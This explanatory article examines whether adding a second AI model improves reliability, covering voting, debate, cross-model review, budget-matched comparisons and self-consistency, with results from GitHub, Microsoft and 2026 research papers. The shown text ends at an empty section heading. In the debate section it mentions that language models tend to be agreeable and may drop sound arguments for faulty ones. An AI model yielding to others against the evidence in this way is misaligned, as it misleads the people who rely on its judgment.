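# How to tell whether adding a second AI model improves reliability

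## What multi-model setups are and why they are expected to help

In a multi-model setup, several AI models, or several copies of one model, contribute to a single output. For example, three models may answer the same question and vote, or one may write a program while another checks it for mistakes. Companies that build these systems often claim that they are more accurate or safer than a single model. The claim sounds plausible, partly because people already work this way (auditors check accounts, editors check copy) and partly because of a short probability calculation. It still has to be tested for each system, and the tests are easy to get wrong.

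### Why one model gives several answers

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In the middle of a long multiplication, a model might give the correct next digit a probability of 80% and spread the other 20% over wrong ones. Some runs will then pick a wrong digit, and the rest of the calculation will build on that error. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Even at zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the output can still vary, because servers process requests in batches and tiny rounding differences between batches occasionally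 change which token is picked when the probabilities are close.

A model asked the same question ten times may answer 42 seven times and something else three times. These counts are useful because an answer that keeps coming up is usually more likely to be correct than one that came up once.

Researchers measure how often a model is right with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. The accuracy score is the percentage of tasks the model gets right. GitHub, the code-hosting company, tested one of its multi-model products on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large, difficult coding problems from open-source projects. The benchmark's score is the percentage of problems a system resolves.

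### The main setups

In the simplest setup, voting, the system collects several answers and keeps the most frequent one. When all the answers are samples from one model, researchers call the method self-consistency. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays or programs are almost never identical, so systems that handle longer work vote on narrower questions. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which several agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) search a proposed code change for bugs in parallel, and other agents then vote on each finding.

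In multi-agent debate, several models, or copies of one model, answer separately, read one another's answers, revise, and then usually vote. The hope is that a model will drop a faulty argument after reading a sound one. But a model can also drop a sound argument for a faulty one, because language models tend to be agreeable. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that this tendency may suppress useful disagreement.

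Self-correction needs only one model, which reviews and revises its own answer without outside information about whether the answer is right. A coding agent that fixes a bug after seeing a test fail has received outside information, so its success is weak evidence about self-correction in this sense.

In cross-model review, one model writes a draft and a different model checks it. Designs differ in what the reviewer may do. In a research preview from GitHub (2026), the critic can read the draft but cannot edit it, and the model that wrote the draft revises it once. In Critique, a feature of Microsoft's Researcher agent, an OpenAI GPT model writes a report, and Claude then makes a second pass to strengthen its structure and completeness before the user gets it.

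Routing sends each request to one of several models. Often only one model works on a request, and the aim is as much to reduce cost as to improve quality. A cascade is a variant in which a cheap model drafts first, and the task goes to a stronger model if the draft fails a quality check.

In merging, one model combines several drafts into one. Since early November 2026, the middle effort level of GitHub's automated code review has used three reviewer models and another model that combines their findings, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). A merged list can keep a bug that only one reviewer found, which a majority vote would throw out. Merging therefore keeps more real bugs than voting does, but also more false alarms unless the combining model filters them well.

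Voting, debate and merging can all run on copies of one model or on different models. The choice matters because copies share the same weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. Their outputs differ only because of random sampling and the text each copy is given. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, distinguishes context independence from model independence. A reviewer has context independence if it has no access to the conversation that produced the work, so a fresh copy of the same model can have it. A reviewer has model independence if it is a different model, typically from a different developer. Song adds that using a different model doesn't guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors, which seems right given how much public text the large developers have in common. Switching to a different model also changes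 how capable the reviewer is, so any improvement may come entirely from greater capability rather than from using a different model.

### Three things that "reliability" can mean

Claims for multi-model setups tend to use the word "reliable" loosely, and it covers at least three properties.

Reliability can mean average accuracy, the share of tasks that come out right, or repeatability, getting the same result from the same input on every run. Models with the same average accuracy can easily differ in repeatability. Suppose two models each average 90% on a benchmark of 100 questions. The first gets the same 90 questions right on every run. The second gets each question right on nine runs out of ten, so its errors change from run to run. Only users of the first model can learn which questions not to give it.

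The remaining sense of reliability is how rarely serious failures happen. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 tasks loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. That difference would not show up in an ordinary benchmark score, but it would decide the choice for many buyers. People who claim that a setup is "safer" usually mean that serious failures are rarer.

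Improving one property of a system can worsen another. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question on 60% of its runs and the right answer on the rest. Taking the majority answer from three samples gives the wrong answer 64.8% of the time, so voting makes the system more repeatable on that question but less accurate.

### The arithmetic of independent votes

The expected benefit can be calculated for three models that vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each model is right with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent, meaning that one model's mistake does not change the probability that another makes one. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, since any one of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972,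 which gives a failure rate of 2.8%, compared with 10% for each model alone.

If each model is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general result for juries in 1785. It also implies that when *p* is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single model, as in the bottom row of the table.

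| Accuracy of each model | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 75% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters have. Above one half it pushes accuracy up, and below one half it pushes accuracy down. (Where there are many possible wrong answers and the errors scatter among them, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, so the outlook is a little better than the table suggests.)

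With only two models, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. If each model is right 90% of the time and they err independently, both are right on 81% of tasks, both are wrong on 1%, and exactly one is right on 18%. On that 18%, the system has to choose between their answers. Always choosing correctly would raise accuracy to 99%, while choosing at random would leave it at 90%, the same as one model alone. The gain from adding the second model therefore depends on how well the system can tell a good answer from a bad one.

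The safety version of the argument uses the same multiplication. If two checks each miss one dangerous output in a hundred, together they would miss one in ten thousand, provided that the second check is no more likely to miss the outputs the first one missed than to miss other dangerous outputs.

The expected gain depends on the models making independent errors, and accuracy scores don't show whether they do. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each get 90 out of 100 tasks right. If all three fail on the same ten tasks, the majority also scores 90, no better than one model alone. If no two fail on the same task, the majority scores 100. But if A and B fail together on five tasks, B and C on five others, and A and C on five more, the majority fails on fifteen tasks and scores 85, worse than any single model, even though each model still fails on only ten. If the errors are independent, the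 majority scores 97.2 on average.

Copies of one model are a slightly different case, because repeated samples are separate random draws. With three samples from the erratic model described above, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. With the steady model, it is right 90% of the time, whether there are three samples or three hundred. Real models fall in between. Their answers vary on some questions and are consistently wrong on others, and sampling again helps on only some of the questions where the answers vary. The main reason to add a different model is that one with other weights might correctly answer questions the original always gets wrong. Whether it does so often enough to matter depends on how many of their errors the two models share.

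There are reasons for optimism besides majority voting. In their review of research on teams of language models, Mieczkowski and colleagues mention cross-checking, combining complementary lines of reasoning, and dividing up material too long for a single model to handle. They also draw on distributed computing, where redundancy lets a network of machines survive the failure of one of them. Redundancy, like voting, doesn't protect against faults that the components share. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the evidence for teams over single agents mixed and highly task-dependent, a much more cautious assessment than the arithmetic of voting alone would suggest.

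### Products that have one model review another

The question is now practical because large software companies sell multi-model setups to ordinary customers. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, includes a reviewing agent named Rubber Duck, which deliberately runs on a different model from the one doing the work. When a Claude model writes the code, a GPT model criticises it. On May 7, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the reverse pairing was available, with a Claude model criticising work by GPT models. On October 28, GitHub (2026) made a broader system, Copilot Fusion, generally available. For each prompt, it chooses between a single model, a cascade, and a critique workflow of draft, review and revision. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) confirmed on November 17 that the three-reviewer code review is also the default effort level, so customers may well be paying for a multi-model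 setup without ever having thought about one.

According to GitHub's launch post for Rubber Duck, self-review is limited by the biases that a model picked up in training. The product's documentation, *About the rubber duck agent*, adds that a different model is "less likely to share the same blind spots", and that the user effectively gets two independent perspectives. Two models from different developers may well share fewer blind spots than two copies of one model, but the multiplication requires independence, which is a much stronger condition.

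Makers of multi-model setups report gains. On SWE-Bench Pro, GitHub found that pairing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger and more expensive model. On problems that span three or more files and would normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) describes a different experiment, which replaced a single reviewing agent with an ensemble. Developers then acted on 47% more comments about high-severity problems per review, and the cost of a review fell by about 8% despite the extra agents.

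Microsoft's figure instead compares its product with a competitor's. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a March 30 post on the company's blog by a staff member posting as gauravanand (2026), reported that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research on a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. The two products differ in much besides the presence of a second model, so we can't tell from this lead how much Claude's second pass contributed.

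## Stating the claim and choosing what to compare against

When Microsoft launched Critique, *One AI isn't enough anymore* (Axios, 2026) relayed the company's statement that the feature had enabled Researcher to score 13.8% higher on a benchmark, without saying what the score was compared against. Many readers probably took it to mean higher than Researcher without Claude. The 13.8% is actually Researcher's 7.0-point lead over Perplexity's product, which gauravanand also expressed as a percentage of Perplexity's score.

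The claim that a second model improves a system can mean at least five things, and each needs its own comparison arm. An arm is one of the systems in a test, all of which run on the same tasks.

1. The setup beats one call to the first model. The comparison is the first model answering once.
2. The setup beats its best single member, meaning the strongest of its models used alone. Testing this requires running every model in the setup alone, including the reviewer.
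3. The setup beats one model given the same budget. This needs a budget-matched control, an arm that spends the same computation on one model in a simple way, such as sampling three answers and voting.
4. The gain comes from the second model being different. The comparison is the same setup with a fresh copy of the first model in the second model's place. Even that is not quite enough, because the second model may also be better.
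5. The gain will hold in real use. The comparison is between the old system and the new one on the work that customers actually bring.

Beating one call to the first model is the easiest test, since many ways of using more computation would pass it. Beating the best single model in the combination is harder. When several models are similar, the top scorer's lead is partly due to luck, so it is safer to use separate tasks to choose the best model or to name it in advance.

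### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a setup in which model A drafts an answer, model B reviews it and A revises. The test has 500 questions and six arms. All the numbers are invented.

| Arm | Calls per question | Right answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A once | 1 | 400 |
| B once | 1 | 422 |
| A drafts, B reviews, A revises | 3 | 424 |
| A drafts, a fresh copy of A reviews, A revises | 3 | 417 |
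| Three votes by A | 3 | 421 |
| Three votes by B | 3 | 433 |

The company could truthfully announce that adding a second model cut errors by 24% compared with one call to A, from 100 to 76. This is the only one of the five claims that the results support.

The setup answered 424 questions correctly, compared with 422 for B, the best single member. No significance test would distinguish a two-question lead from chance. A customer who dropped A and called B once would get nearly the same accuracy with a third of the calls.

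The budget comparison depends on which model gets the budget. Three votes by A give 421, so a company that ran only that control could report a narrow win. Three votes by B give 433, nine more than the setup. A buyer who can afford three calls and already has access to both models would want to know about the second control, and on these numbers there is no case for the setup over simply letting B vote. (Counting calls is only a rough way to match budgets, because a call that reads a long draft costs more than one that reads a short question.)

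These results don't show that the gain comes from using a different model. B as reviewer gives 424 right answers and a copy of A gives 417, so 17 of the 24 extra right answers appeared without a different model. The other seven could be due to chance, or to B being better at these questions, with 84.4% right against 80% for A. To attribute them to the difference between the models, the company would need a reviewer that is different from A but no more capable, and none of the six arms has one.

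The table does not measure reliability in real use. The 500 questions may be easier, shorter or more clearly worded than those customers ask, and customers may care much more about some errors than others.

Running each arm several times would show how much its score varies when the setup stays the same. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small example from AI code review. Two arms received identical prompts in their first round, and one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20. Kwon did not verify that the model version and settings had stayed the same, but a tester who had given the two arms different reviewers might easily have credited the reviewers with the difference.

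### Which comparisons published tests include

GitHub's launch post for Rubber Duck supports the claim that Sonnet with a GPT-5.4 reviewer beats Sonnet alone. Opus, the stronger model in that comparison and not part of the pair, did better alone than the pair did. The post has no score for GPT-5.4 alone, for Sonnet with a second Sonnet as reviewer, or for Sonnet with the reviewer's budget used in some simpler way. Its results therefore don't rule out that GPT-5.4 alone would solve as many problems as the pair.

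*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested most of the missing arms with another pair of models on 116 programming-contest problems. One model drafted a program. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft and wrote the final version without running any code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
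|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gets most of the benefit of a Claude review by reviewing its own drafts. Claude's review raises GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, an 18.1-point gain that a company selling the pair could advertise, but self-review gains 12.9 points. Claude alone passes 91.4%, two tasks more than the pair, and costs about $0.23 per task against $0.44. Xiang and colleagues did not test voting, but a single call to Claude was cheaper than the pair and at least as accurate, so their results give no reason to think the pair would beat one model on the same budget. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs instead, it broke 13 working ones and repaired only three failing ones.

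Some of the repairs had little to do with reasoning. In one case the reviewer removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading program from reading a draft. That counts as a gain on the benchmark, though a few lines of ordinary code could have made the same fix.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from organisational psychology to describe how well teams that discuss a problem perform. A team achieves weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best one. They had teams of four models from OpenAI and Anthropic discuss problems for four rounds and then vote, on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. The teams consistently achieved weak synergy but fell short of their best member on all five benchmarks, by only half a point to two points on four of them and by 10.5 points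 on the fifth, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Gaps of a point or two on 100 problems could be due to chance, so discussion appears to have added nothing over the best member on four benchmarks and to have hurt performance on one.

The paper's headline figures are much worse, with shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1%, because the comparison is with a hypothetical system that answers correctly whenever any member does. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, that hypothetical system scores 47.5%, the best member 29% and the team 28%. The team therefore falls 41.1% short of the hypothetical system and one point short of its best member. The larger figure is useful for measuring how much a perfect way of choosing between answers could add, but customers can't buy such a system.

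Teams of different models sometimes beat their best member. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared a mix of three models with the best of the three on formal logic problems, using the same number of agents on each side. The mix scored higher, even when the agents running the best model had varied prompts. This is a good comparison because it gives the best model as many attempts as the mix, but the result covers only one benchmark.

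*EULER* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for mathematical discovery, matches budgets more strictly, with equal caps on tokens, tool use and computing cost. A single agent resolved 9.6 problems on average, several copies of one model in different roles resolved 11.1, and different models in those roles resolved 12.8. So almost half of the improvement came from dividing up the work, without a second model. The rest is evidence for mixing models. However, the average of 9.6 doesn't show how the strongest of the three models did alone, and the mix may have done better because it put a more capable model in a role where that mattered.

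A more structured process does not guarantee a better use of the budget. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and compared a five-stage review process from Google with simpler reviews by the same Claude model. The five-stage process found 44.9% of the defects, a single reviewer found 50.4%, and three separate single reviews pooled together found 54.4%, in less total machine time than the five stages took. All three figures are lower than they would otherwise be because a third of the defects contradicted requirements that none of these reviewers could read. The pooled reviews also produced about 69 findings per document, including duplicates, compared with 21 from the five-stage process, so their advantage would shrink for a team with little time to read.

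Evidence about real use is harder to find. GitHub's live code-review experiment, which counted the comments that developers acted on, comes closer to measuring real use than any benchmark here. Xiang and colleagues used contest problems with no surrounding codebase, and their reviewer could not run tests, whereas coding agents at work usually can. Gains in real use could therefore be larger or smaller than the ones they measured.

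### Different, or just better?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest support for the claim that a difference between the models itself helps. It tests how well models judge whether answers are right, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. It measures verifier gain, which is the share of right answers among those the checker accepts minus the share among all the solver's answers. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the solver and checker came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself. They also shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike, because checkers accepted more wrong answers that resembled their own.

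This fits the theory of shared blind spots well, but differences in ability may explain part of it. A model checking itself always checks a solver as good as it is, while a strong model checking models from other families will often check weaker solvers, which make more mistakes that are probably also easier to spot. Two strong models will also tend to write similar solutions because both are usually right.

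Song tested the question on reviews of ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these 30 artifacts and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Song ran three reviews of each artifact under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions. In four conditions, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work, with or without the request that had produced it. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

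Single reviews showed no clear advantage for an outside model. Song scored them on F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its findings that match a planted error. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Claude in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model from the writer, scored 24.0%.

One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts where every session succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference.

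In the run behind the 56.7% figure, one GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. The mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4's greater ability. If the gain came mainly from combining different models, the mixed pair should also clearly beat two GPT-5.4 reviews. It found six more errors than they did, which could reflect a modest benefit from mixing or none.

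The data have problems too, most of which Song reports. Song, the sole author, reused baseline sessions from earlier solo preprints. Song excluded one of the three runs in which Claude reviewed in its original conversation, because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so nobody could confirm that they were unedited model output. The remaining Claude sessions exist only as transcriptions without the raw output, and the main comparison relies on some of them.

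The reviewers also worked under different conditions. Claude ran through the Claude Code agent tool, GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's Codex agent and Gemini through a plain API, each with its own system instructions or none. Codex can read files in the folder where it runs. Song did not record which folder that was, though no GPT-5.4 finding mentions an answer file. The prompts for the headline pairs were meant to be identical, but Song did not record what the Claude sessions actually received. In other comparisons, one reviewer saw the original request and the other did not. Such context can greatly affect what a reviewer finds. When Farrag gave a fresh reviewer the conversation behind a design, presented as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, the reviewer found 94.8% of the decisions that the document had left out. The same model found 62.4% with the document alone.

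The matching program may have favoured GPT-5.4, because it compared the words of each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English. The choice of run also mattered, since Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Even so, the worst combination of runs for the mixed pair (44.7%) beat the best for two Claude reviews (42.7%), so the mixed pair's advantage looks fairly solid within this experiment. But on the one outside dataset that Song tried, a public collection of mistakes by older models, a mixed pair found only half a percentage point more of the errors than two same-model reviews.

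Song suggests an experiment that varies the writer, the reviewer and the context independently. Xiang and colleagues' four review arms already vary the writer and reviewer this way. Each model writes once and reviews once across the two cross-model arms, and does the same across the two same-model arms, so differences in ability should roughly cancel out. The cross-model arms passed 200 tasks in total (96 and 104), and the same-model arms passed 204 (106 and 98). On these tasks, there is no sign that a reviewer helped because it was a different model from the writer. The cancellation is imperfect because Claude's drafts failed on only ten tasks, which left any reviewer little to repair. Repeating the design with two models of similar strength, on harder tasks, would remove most of that problem.

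## Giving both sides the same computation

Extra computation tends to raise accuracy even without a second model. If a test gives a multi-model setup three calls and a single model only one, it may show a gain that the single model could have matched with three calls.

A model can use extra computation by reasoning for longer. Language models do roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, so a model that writes out intermediate steps does more calculation in total and can build on its earlier steps. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) measured the effect on questions that require several linked facts. Single models averaged 29.0% when capped at 100 reasoning tokens (tokens written while working towards an answer). Raising the cap to 1,000 increased the average to 41.8%, and raising it to 10,000 added less than one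 percentage point.

Another way is to make several attempts and combine them. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tried several such methods with copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The best method scored 7.1 points higher than a single answer, using up to about 20 times the computation. It scored only 2.7 points higher than sampling ten answers and voting.

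### Choosing a unit

"The same computation" can mean several things. Suppose a question is 1,000 tokens long. Model A writes a 2,000-token draft, model B reads the question and draft and writes a 500-token review, and A reads all three and writes a 2,000-token revision. The control draws several 2,000-token answers from A and votes among them. Both models cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and both write 100 tokens a second. The last column gives the number of answers the control would need to match the two-model setup's computation.

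| Unit | Draft, review, revise | One sample | Matching samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens generated | 4,500 | 2,000 | 2.25 |
| All tokens processed | 12,000 | 3,000 | 4 |
| Money | 6.0 cents | 2.2 cents | 2.7 |
| Elapsed time | 45 seconds | 20 seconds | any number, run in parallel |

Counting calls is fair when the calls are alike, for example when every system answers the same short questions independently, but it understates the computation used by systems whose models take one another's output as input. Counting only generated tokens leaves out that input entirely. Counting all tokens includes it but gives it too much weight, since hardware can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones in sequence. Providers usually charge several times more for output tokens than for input tokens.

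Many recent models also write reasoning tokens that the provider hides from customers but charges for, so a count of visible text can leave out most of a model's computation. If B wrote 6,000 hidden tokens during its review in the example above, the setup would cost twice as much, but its visible output would be the same.

Tokens are a poor unit for comparing different models because a token from a large model takes more calculation than one from a small model. Researchers who run the models themselves can instead count arithmetic operations, usually called FLOPs (floating-point operations). Wunderlich and colleagues also estimated the time needed to move a model's weights from memory to the processor. Answers generated in parallel can share those transfers, but a chain of revisions must repeat them, so two methods with equal FLOPs may use the hardware for different lengths of time.

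Money is the natural unit for a buyer, and it covers reading, writing and hidden reasoning in one figure. But prices include profit margins and discounts, and a result can change when a provider updates its prices. Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting for the answer. Matching on elapsed time favours voting, because the samples can run at the same time, while a reviewer has to wait for a draft.

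Some systems also cost money to design before they answer any questions. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included the cost of searching for a good design in its comparison. With GPT-5, ADAS, a design-search system, cost $832 on a science benchmark, compared with $46 for five-sample voting. But the benchmark had only 166 questions. An $800 search adds $4.82 per question if there are 166 questions, and less than a tenth of a cent if there are a million. It is best to report the search cost and the cost per question separately, so that readers can work out the total for their own number of questions. The human work of choosing prompts and designs is also part of the search, and the control should get a similar amount.

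Setting the same limits for every arm doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount of computation. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven single- and multi-agent configurations of GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks, with shared limits on the number of steps. The configurations still differed in how many calls they made and how many tokens they used. A tester should record what each arm actually used, and preferably run the control at several budgets. The control's results form a curve of accuracy against cost, and the multi-model setup has to score above that curve at its own cost. The tester then doesn't need a control that costs exactly the same, and can also see whether the single model would keep improving with a larger budget.

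### Self-consistency as the standard control

For questions with short answers, the usual budget-matched control is self-consistency, which means sampling one model several times and choosing the most common final answer. The tester sets the temperature high enough for the model's reasoning to vary, typically 0.7 to 1.0, and extracts the final answer from each response. The responses are generated independently, and only their final answers are counted.

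Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40, a gain of 17.9 points. That is more than most reported gains from multi-model setups, and it came from one model with no reviewer, debate or assigned roles, though with 40 times as many samples. A setup that makes six calls should be compared with a vote over roughly six samples, not 40.

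Later tests have mostly found smaller gains. Wunderlich and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.3% to 68.7% with ten samples, and more samples didn't clearly help. Jwalapuram and colleagues used five samples with two reasoning models from 2025. Their benchmarks included GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp-Plus (questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents), and a set of financial puzzles they wrote.

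| Benchmark | GPT-5, one sample | GPT-5, five votes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one sample | Gemini 2.5 Pro, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.1% | 87.4% | 77.1% | 83.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 29.9% | 33.9% | 25.6% | 26.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.3% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| Financial puzzles | 48.5% | 57.0% | not run | not run |

The gains range from almost nothing to 8.4 points. The Gemini figures come from single runs on fewer than 300 questions per benchmark, so Gemini's six-point gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to ten questions. Newer models probably gain less on the same questions, because they get more of them right on the first attempt. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) makes this argument about modern models in general, and reports that gains levelled off early and sometimes became losses at high sample counts.

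Those losses conflict with the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples. That is true only for questions where the model's most likely answer is right. If its most likely answer is wrong, a vote over more samples returns that answer more often. A benchmark contains both kinds of question, so its total score can rise, level off or fall as samples are added.

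*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared voting among 64 samples with using one sample on hard science problems, and found that voting lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of the problems. Voting could still raise their total score if it gained more on the other problems than it lost on these. The paper also tested whether a few samples could show which problems were worth voting on, but neither agreement among the samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next tokens was a reliable guide.

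Reasoning models may be especially prone to repeating the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models, without changing their weights, and collected 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The pattern also held in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both versions got wrong, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because reasoning models fail on harder questions. On questions with no fixed list of options, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Agreement among a reasoning model's samples is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than it would be if the samples were independent.

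Giving more weight to confident answers did not help. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

Voting is also hard to use on open-ended answers, because they rarely match. Jwalapuram and colleagues say their control was a five-sample majority vote even on SWE-Bench Lite, where each answer is a change to a codebase and a vote needs some rule for deciding which changes count as the same. GPT-5's score rose from 43.9% with one sample to 57.1% with five, but the five-sample arm cost 19 times as much, so the two arms must have differed in more than the number of samples. For open-ended work, a tester can give one model a longer reasoning budget, pool several independent outputs as Farrag did with design reviews, or have the same model choose the best of several drafts.

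### Equal caps on reasoning tokens

Tran and Kiela begin with a theoretical argument that one agent should do at least as well as several. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. The agents write *M* from *C*, so the messages can lose information about *Y* but can't add any. This is the data processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*), where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The lowest error rate achievable from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*, because an agent with *C* could write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would have.

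The proof is sound, but it assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, and real models often overlook or misread details in long texts. It also assumes that the agent can do unlimited calculation. By the same reasoning, a model's own intermediate steps add no information about the answer, since the model derives them from the question, yet it clearly helps to write them out. If the team combines different models, an ideal agent could reproduce whatever the second model would write, but the actual first model may lack the knowledge to do so. The proof shows that passing messages can lose information, but it leaves open whether the benefits of a team outweigh that loss.

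To find out, Tran and Kiela used two datasets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue. A multi-hop question links several facts, as in "Who was mayor of the city where the inventor of the zip was born?" They tested four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The single agent received the whole reasoning budget in one call. Five multi-agent designs divided the same budget among copies of the same model:

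- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, and agents work through them in order.
- Parallel subtasks: agents work on separate parts of the question at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each receive the whole question.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

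The table gives the average accuracy over all models and both datasets.

| Design | Cap of 100 tokens | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads by three points or more. At 10,000, it is about level with the three best teams, so a larger token budget removes most of the disadvantage of splitting up the work. None of these designs takes a plain majority vote, so the experiment doesn't compare teams with self-consistency.

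The teams' lead at 100 tokens is probably an artefact, at least for Gemini, because Google's interface doesn't strictly enforce the requested reasoning budget. At a requested budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 200 tokens of reasoning as a single agent and about 750 as a sequential team, because the team made several calls and each overran. The reported counts were also hard to interpret. At a requested budget of 10,000, the interface reported an average of 1,687 reasoning tokens for the single agent on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The visible text may be a summary of longer hidden reasoning, so neither number is a reliable measure of computation. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the requested budgets, the only quantity they could control.

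Even where the caps worked, agents didn't have to use their full allowance. On FRAMES with a cap of 10,000 tokens, the single DeepSeek agent used 960 on average and scored 45.6%, while the ensemble used 3,163 and scored 45.8%. The single agent would probably have looked better here if both had used the same number of tokens.

The clearest win for a team was on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a cap of 5,000 tokens, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%, a gap too large to put down to chance. But debate also used about three times as many tokens by the interface's count. When Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, it scored 45.5% with half as many tokens as debate. Prompting the single agent to use more of its budget thus cut debate's lead from 5.1 percentage points to 1.5.

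### Automatically designed systems against five votes

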